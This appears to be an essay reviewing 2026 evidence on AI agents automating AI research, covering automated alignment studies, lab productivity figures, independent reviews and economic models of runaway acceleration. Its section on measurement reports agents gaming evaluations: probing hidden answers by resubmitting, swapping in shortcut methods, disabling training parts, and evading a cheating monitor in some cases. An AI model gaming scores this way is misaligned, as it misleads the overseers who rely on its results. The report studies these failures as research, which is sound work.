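A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was designed to make narrow tricks less effective. Agents worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open-weight models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

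The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that solved two but did nothing for a third scored zero. The best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. When an agent optimised only one benchmark, its methods didn't generalise, which is good evidence that the wider scoring helped.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed anything, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the people never saw a result, so they couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. An agent whose first method did that badly would have tried another.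 Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, and a fairer one would let the people see their scores and try again for as long as the agents did.

In a cleaner comparison from the same study, 30 runs began from one of the human ideas and 30 others chose their own direction, and the two groups scored similarly. So for problems like these, a specific suggestion from an experienced researcher did not measurably improve scores. In the April study, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague starting point helped a great deal, because agents left to themselves all settled on similar ideas.

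Chen and colleagues also got further with a production-grade model than the April study had. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The data raised that version's score to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. The 7-point difference probably understates how far behind the agent was, because the agent was optimising for this audit while Anthropic's own training had to serve many other purposes. Anthropic's blog called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's own title describes the agents' work more accurately because it specifies "well-characterized" failures.

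#### Training a model for general use

*RSI Arena* (2026) tested ten AI agents on a broader task, training a language model. It measured how much of the gap to the model NVIDIA Instruct each trained model closed on 12 benchmarks. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra closed a median of 76% of the gap, the next two closed 57% and 52%, and the worst closed 32%. Ten of the 120 scores were better than NVIDIA Instruct's, and those ten were all on four of the benchmarks.

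Agents that used more computing power didn't produce models people rated more highly. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, while two other agents used about 1,000 each and got lower ratings. This is weak evidence about computing power in general because there were only ten agents, but it suggests that choosing what to run mattered more here than running a lot.

Closing three quarters of the gap to an existing model is impressive engineering, but other developers had already solved the problems the agent faced. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can improve on the best models. For AI research to sustain its own acceleration, agents would have to make gains that nobody has made before.

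### Answering an open question

Researchers usually test AI on a whole research project by submitting an AI-written paper to a conference and seeing whether the reviewers accept it. Trehan and Chopra made four attempts, using six AI agents for the stages from the first idea to the outline of the paper. Three attempts failed. In one, training was so slow that it was only 1% complete when the agent hit its limits, so the agent switched to a simpler method and abandoned the idea it was supposed to test. The fourth attempt produced a paper about why a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, doesn't work well. Agents4Science, an experimental conference for papers with AI as the first author, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one.

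Trehan and Chopra's one acceptance in four tries is informative because they also reported the failures. Developers who report only their acceptances don't reveal how many papers they submitted. Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

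Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had written a paper but not yet published it, gave an agent the same question, and asked the researchers to review what it produced. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the problem. The two questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect that the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model usually receives. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model, and more money for experiments.

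Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The problems began once the agents had evidence to compare with those hypotheses.

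In the project on tables, the agent looked for a warning signal inside the model. It tried six approaches in small experiments, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

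An AI reviewer also read the agents' drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. A researcher who got the same reviews might have started again with better data, which the agents had the time and money to do. To check whether the agents' software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. That agent found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

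Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the organisers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. The rules also required a paper, so an agent couldn't stop and report that it had no good result. I don't think these problems explain scores of 1 and 2, but they make it harder to say how far the agents were from an acceptable paper. Models released since July may do better, which a rerun on new unpublished papers would show.

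### People working with AI

In all of these tests the agent works alone, but researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. The best-known experiment on AI as an assistant is METR's 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

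The slowdown result is out of date because the programmers used tools from early 2025, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed. If experienced people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster or slower, a survey of researchers who say it doubles their output needs an independent check.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The tools had become so useful that many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the experiment difficult to run. AI was likely to help most on those tasks, so METR thought the true benefit was probably larger.

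These were programming tasks, and an equivalent trial of AI researchers would be more relevant. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such a trial would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

### Which steps agents replace

In controlled tests, agents can now replace people in much of the work between a clear goal and a measured result. They read the literature, write and repair the code, run the experiments and tune the settings. Given a good score to follow, they can also choose which method to try next. *TasteVal* and the August study are strong evidence for this last ability, which once seemed to require a person. Nobody has shown agents replacing people at choosing the goal, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that a project needs a fresh start.

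This division could partly reflect which tests people have built. Anthropic chose its April problem because it had a single objective measure of success, while Kirgis and colleagues chose theirs because they lacked one. Neither is a random sample of an AI laboratory's work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is raising well-chosen scores, agents could automate much of it even if they can't write a good paper.

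The scores are often too high. The August agents' result for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good but chance moved each score up or down by a couple of points, the highest score would be about 5 points above the method's true value. A person who submitted one idea would get no such advantage. Retesting the winner on new data removes most of this error, so the held-out benchmark is more convincing than the headline comparison with people.

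Agents also cheat. In the April study, one was supposed to learn from the weak model's answers to mathematics problems, but it noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and used that instead. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing their answer to one question, resubmitting everything, and checking whether the score had gone up. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work, which would also have stopped most of the research. In METR's speedrun test, agents switched off parts of the training just before the end of the run.

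In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may not have detected every case. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A careful organiser can look for cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which honest agents produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking them can spot. A held-out benchmark won't reveal these errors if the work has no score. Shadow evaluations offer some protection because the reviewers have already studied the question for months, but each evaluation uses up an unpublished paper and days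 of an expert's time.

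## What AI laboratories report about their own research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from records of their own daily work. These figures can show how much of that work agents now do, which controlled tests can't, because the organisers of a test choose what the agents work on. Both companies sell the agents they describe, which gives them a reason to report large numbers. They also have a reason to be cautious, because evidence that AI is close to automating AI research could lead regulators to intervene or trigger the companies' own safety rules.

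### Anthropic's index

In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026), Anthropic tries to measure how much of its own research and development is automated. It sorts internal records into pieces of work, rates each piece on Epoch AI's six-level scale, largely using Claude, and then calculates the share of work at each level. The table gives Epoch AI's definition of each level, with an invented example in which a training run has crashed.

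| Level | AI's part | What happens after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | An engineer reads the logs and fixes the fault |
| AL1 | Marginal | She asks the AI what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | The AI writes a script to search the logs, and she checks everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | The AI tests several explanations, but she decides which to pursue and puts the findings together |
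| AL4 | Leads | She asks the AI to fix the crash, corrects its course if necessary and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The AI finds and fixes the fault with little or no human involvement |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's work in February 2026 and 26% by August. More than 90% of the work in August was at or above AL3, the level at which the AI does large parts of the work but a person directs it closely. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous, so subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3.

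AI leading 26% of the work wouldn't speed up research much by itself. If that work had taken 26 days of a 100-day project and people no longer spent any time on it, the project would take 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the work that people still direct.

Steady improvement can look sudden on a scale with only six levels, which may explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Many kinds of work may have been just below AL4 in February because the agent usually got stuck once along the way. A slightly more reliable agent would then raise them all to AL4 at about the same time. Progress could also stall if most of the remaining work is much harder to hand over.

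Some people still extrapolate the index. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the rest of the work will move up the scale as easily as the first quarter of it did.

Claude can rate far more records than people could read, but it may rate the work of other copies of Claude too generously. If Anthropic switches to a newer model for the ratings, that model may also apply the scale differently. People could check for both problems by rating a sample of work from February and another from August without knowing which was which.

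Work that leaves no record would be harder to correct for. Two researchers might talk over lunch and drop a bad idea, saving a month of experiments, and nothing in the company's files would show it. The index may therefore omit some of the decisions that are hardest to automate. Epoch AI raises the opposite possibility, that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A list of human tasks would then leave out most of what mattered.

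### Finishing work without help

OpenAI reports how often its agents finish an assignment. When it announced its automated research intern in September, the company said that people still set research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Such agents can save researchers a lot of time, but researchers can't rely on them to finish a day's work unsupervised.

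Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. That reading became harder to defend in November, when OpenAI reported that agents' rate of unaided success on two-to-four-hour assignments had doubled since March. But the rate could also rise because researchers had learned which assignments suit the agents, and it could stay flat while the agents improved if researchers gave them harder ones.

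Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude's coding sessions on the most open-ended problems succeeded 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier. One session dealt with a routine upgrade that had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

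Anthropic's 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour assignments, because the companies used different tasks and definitions of success. At Anthropic, a separate copy of Claude reads the session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

People correct an agent only when they notice a mistake, so success rates of this kind can also rise because people have stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the number of interventions doesn't show whether a researcher understands the agent's code or only reacts when something fails. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models carry out, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. A crash is obvious to everyone, but a researcher who doesn't read the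 code may never find out that an agent scored an experiment slightly wrongly.

### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make the small decisions that steer a research project. It looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

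Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made a better decision than the researcher 51% of the time. By April, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. All the models were tested on the same moments, so this is reasonable evidence that the newer one makes better decisions, though it relies on another Claude model's judgment of which decisions were better.

At moments when the researcher had chosen badly, Mythos Preview's suggestions were better 64% of the time. Another researcher would probably have improved on many of those choices too, so the result isn't evidence that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates applied to all decisions, Mythos Preview's suggestions would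 be better more than half the time only if the researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. A useful next test would ask other researchers to suggest a step at the same moments, which would show how much of the 64% comes from having a second try.

Claude does much better when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training hasn't sped up nearly as much.

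Anthropic argues that automating this kind of work could be enough for rapid progress, even if Claude never develops good judgment about what to research. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude does nearly all of that work, each researcher can direct many more projects.

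This is plausible, but the remaining decisions limit the gain, as the last days do in the 100-day project. A researcher who now spends only 5% of her time choosing directions could direct 20 times as much work if she did nothing else, but she would have to choose well among 20 times as many results. Anthropic already has trouble with this because its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. More experiments also need more computing power, even if they take little human time.

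Anthropic expects that an AI able to do its own research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. That would directly answer the question of general capability, but these internal figures don't test it because they cover only AI research and software engineering.

### What employees say about their own productivity

The companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The figure also appears in the model's system card, which Anthropic publishes to describe the model's abilities and risks.

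METR (2026) got much lower numbers when it surveyed technical workers. Across several questions, their median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. They estimated that they worked 3 times as fast with AI as without it.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median or typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers, for March 2025 | Value of their work | 1.3 times |
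| Technical workers, for March 2026 | Value of their work | 2 times |
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Output on projects they would have done anyway | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

Part of the difference comes from the questions asked. METR expected people to report larger gains in speed than in value, because AI makes it worthwhile to do things that weren't worth doing before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says that work like this wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes didn't save four years of work. A more accurate measure of their value would be what the company would have been willing to pay for them.

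Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its March poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on regardless. Its staff may also really have gained more than the workers METR surveyed, since they had a better model than most of those workers could use and much of their work is programming, where AI helps most. But Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat below 4, partly because the respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Such estimates can be very wrong, as in METR's randomised trial, where programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

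The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

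The trend in these answers is a little more informative than the numbers themselves. If people always exaggerate by about the same factor, a rise from 4 to 12 still means the tools improved a great deal. But the people, the questions and the models all changed between the polls, so even the trend is uncertain.

Anthropic has also used a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research and development. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. The report relied mainly on the survey because most of Anthropic's tests of whether models could work autonomously had become too easy to be informative, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.

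METR (2026) decided in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR asked for a larger sample and more finely graded answers. With a sample of 16, about a sixth of the staff could disagree even if everyone sampled was chosen at random and gave the same answer. Those who disagree might also be the ones who have found the best ways of using the model.

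By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why code grows faster than research

The most widely repeated figures are about code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure, 80%, for his company. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

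Most of the 80% of code that Claude writes could be additional code rather than a replacement for the engineers' old work. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. The other 160 lines are still more than her old total, though some of them probably came from automatic tools, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

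Someone also has to check the additional code. Suppose a change used to take four days to write and one day to review. If Claude now writes it instantly, an engineer can finish one change a day, five times as many as before. To finish eight times as many, she would have to cut the review time for each by more than a third. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

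One solution is to have AI do the reviewing too. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which good engineers had missed. Because it would have missed the rest, the company can't yet replace human reviewers without accepting more risk.

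People in open-source projects may be coping with the growing amount of code by checking it less. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had gone up while the number of human review comments per line had gone down. Accounts that run large numbers of agents got far fewer comments per line. This could be because AI writes cleaner code that needs fewer comments, and many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as a person's. The number of bugs found later could show whether the code is better or the reviewers are tired, which can't be determined from the number of comments.

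Outside the laboratories, much of the additional coding doesn't lead to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, fit the parts together and test the result, and users have limited time for new software.

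AI laboratories differ in that they don't need to find users for each experiment. An agent's code is useful if it helps to find a better training method, even if nobody runs it again. But there is probably a similar gap between the number of experiments and the improvement in methods, because most additional experiments won't lead to a better method, and a company can test only a few of the promising ones at full scale.

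This could explain why Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold gain while METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. If AI made 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, research overall would go about twice as fast. The baselines also differ, because the staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, whereas METR compared October 2026 with a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. The figures are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other.

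### Better measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside groups could use. Several of them would show whether AI is replacing researchers or only making them busier.

The most direct test of whether research tasks still need people is a trial that gives the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. If AI alone does as well as the teams, people could leave that kind of task to it. The results would depend on which tasks the organisers choose.

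Other measures use information that companies already have or could easily collect. Software could record how researchers divide their time between writing code, running experiments and checking results. If AI takes over the experiments, the time people spend on them should fall. Companies could also report how many researchers they employ and what share of their research budget goes on computing. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If AI replaces staff, that share should rise, and computing power should move from training runs towards running the company's own agents.

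Any one of these measures could change for reasons other than automation. The capital share would also rise if chips became more expensive, and the number of researchers would fall if a competitor hired them away. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. If a laboratory's output stayed the same while it hired fewer researchers and they spent less time on experiments, automation would be a much more likely explanation.

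They also want companies to record what people are losing control of. A company could list the actions that AI may take without approval, and survey staff about how far AI influenced major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. It could also count the defects in finished work and compare them with how closely people had checked it. This last measure would help explain a fall in corrections. If defects fell too, the agents had probably improved, but if defects rose, people had probably stopped checking.

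Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results voluntarily, because these help with marketing and recruitment, while weak results may go unpublished. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

### What an outside check would need

METR has come closest to independently checking what laboratories report. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers saw internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on agents, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Mowshowitz, who quotes the full list, adds that they also interviewed about 15 key staff.

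This access let METR test explanations that outsiders could only guess about. METR is confident that the faster progress didn't come from a faster increase in training compute, and it attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. When it included newer, unreleased models, METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), up from 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

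These numbers come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate real improvement. METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

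His reason is fair, since the details could well help competitors. But the redactions would also hide any evidence that didn't fit Anthropic's account, and readers can't tell whether there was any. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second group with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

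An experiment can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a company's records. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

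Because assignment was random, the participants' enthusiasm for AI can't explain the result, though it might in a survey. But the pilot covers only one well-defined task, and it compares two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. METR could learn more by repeating the pilot with open-ended research questions, where agents do much worse.

None of these measures covers whether anyone at the laboratory still understands the research, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking this with audits. Independent auditors would choose a recent piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who couldn't use AI to answer. If nobody understood the important parts, development of that work would stop until somebody did. If 10% of all work would fail such an audit, a pilot of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot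 would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory's staff about 150, which is very little for a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research.

Audits and experiments couldn't show whether Anthropic as a whole was speeding up, so someone outside the company would have to see the evidence it redacted. Anthropic could share that evidence confidentially with a government without revealing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful approach suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic. A government could also ask every large developer for the same measurements, whereas METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

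## Estimates of whether replacing researchers would keep progress accelerating

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the pace would keep rising if the company stopped hiring researchers and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues used public figures to try to answer that question for the industry. They tentatively conclude that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, but one of the three numbers they need is close to a guess.

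### The 15% threshold

They rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Research effort here combines human researchers, computing power for experiments and the AI systems that help with research.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate from the study behind Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assume research effort triples too, because staff numbers and computing power have both grown at roughly that rate. These assumptions give a return of about 1.

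For the third factor, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used to train them. Ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more points, an elasticity of 6.5 in the units they use. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute would.

With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to speed up. This means each extra index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Yearly figures give the same threshold. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 7 points, and in the past, research effort had to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling. If those 7 points triple research effort by themselves, which takes roughly 15% per point, progress can hold its pace without new researchers or chips.

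Nobody has measured how much uplift each point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported in March. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, which is below the threshold. This estimate is rough because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

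### Changing the inputs

The economists also list a much faster estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, citing Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table shows whether their conclusion holds at four of the rates they list. Only the 15% and 9% figures come from their calculation. The others come from changing one or two of their inputs and keeping the rest fixed.

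| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per index point | Fourfold uplift (9% per point) | Twofold uplift (4% per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | Falls short | Falls short |
| 3-fold | 15% | Falls short | Falls short |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | Falls short | Falls short |
| 10-fold | 7% | Passes | Falls short |

The conclusion reverses under the tenfold estimate, but the original conclusion holds with a twofold uplift, the top of the range that METR found among technical workers. With a fourfold uplift, the conclusion changes if algorithmic efficiency grows at least about sevenfold a year. If efficiency only triples each year, staff would have to be about 12 times as productive as they were at the start of the 16 points for the conclusion to change.

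Algorithmic progress therefore seems to matter most, because its published estimates are so far apart. But the tenfold figure doesn't fit well with the other numbers. With an elasticity of 6.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would add 15 points a year to the index. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 more. Together they would add about 25 points a year, but the best score has risen by only about 14.

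Lowering the elasticity until these figures are consistent returns the threshold to about 13%, and a fourfold uplift is again too small. The tenfold estimate then changes the conclusion only if training compute is growing by less than about 30% a year. Companies have published too little since 2024 to rule that out, but they have been buying chips much faster than that.

How much a better model adds to research effort is therefore the most important input, and it has no direct estimate. The 9% is probably too high, because it describes the productivity of staff, who are only part of the effort. The economists cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and they assume that an input's effect on research effort is proportional to its share of spending. On that basis, a 9% gain in staff productivity raises research effort by only 3%, which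 is too little to keep progress accelerating even with tenfold algorithmic progress.

However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Anthropic's staff estimated in October that they were 12 times as productive with AI. If the index rose by about 8 points between the two polls, productivity rose from 4 to 12 times by about 14% per point, before any reduction for the staff's share of spending. Both polls are weak evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow as models become more useful.

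They suggest a second way to estimate the missing factor, without polls. A company can do more automated research by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. They infer from older studies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending used to run AI gives the missing factor. Even if a point is worth 30% more copies, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold.

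Nobody outside the companies knows that share. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. This growth would strengthen the feedback from better models. But it would also mean research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which lowers the return to research and raises the threshold.

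### A second calibration

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gets a result much closer to the threshold, partly because it is about the long run. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually sustain an acceleration with a fixed number of researchers and chips, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's models add enough to research. For the acceleration to be sustained, AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and become efficient enough at the tasks it already does. Each requirement has its own return, which must exceed 1.

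For the first, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a similar doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

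Tadepalli's calculation depends on long tasks being hard mainly because they are long. METR measures time horizons on tasks whose results a program or a person can check. If models with longer time horizons are little better at recognising when a project needs a fresh start, the share of research left to people will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli calculates.

The second return is only 1.07. The computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to support the next doubling. Earlier studies of subjects from computer chess to language models mostly put the return to software research between 0.8 and 4.

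Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published estimates, and both requirements held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on one input, the speed of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth led to a self-sustaining acceleration, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

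Cunningham and colleagues leave this kind of efficiency out of their main calculation. In an appendix, they treat it as an extra feedback loop that could push the total above the threshold, since cheaper AI researchers can do more research. They think the loop is currently weak because agents in METR's speedrun test mostly stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars. Claude Opus 5.5's later results on *TasteVal*, where people never overtook it within the budgets tested, suggest that the loop may have become stronger.

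### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, but those researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. If it is above 1, a company short of compute can make up for it with enough careful work by researchers. Extra researchers help less and less if it is below 1, until research depends almost entirely on the supply of compute. A software-only explosion would then require algorithmic progress to accelerate even with a constant human staff, which they find fairly implausible.

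The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, during which computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, this suggests that computing power and labor are good substitutes. The first version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1.

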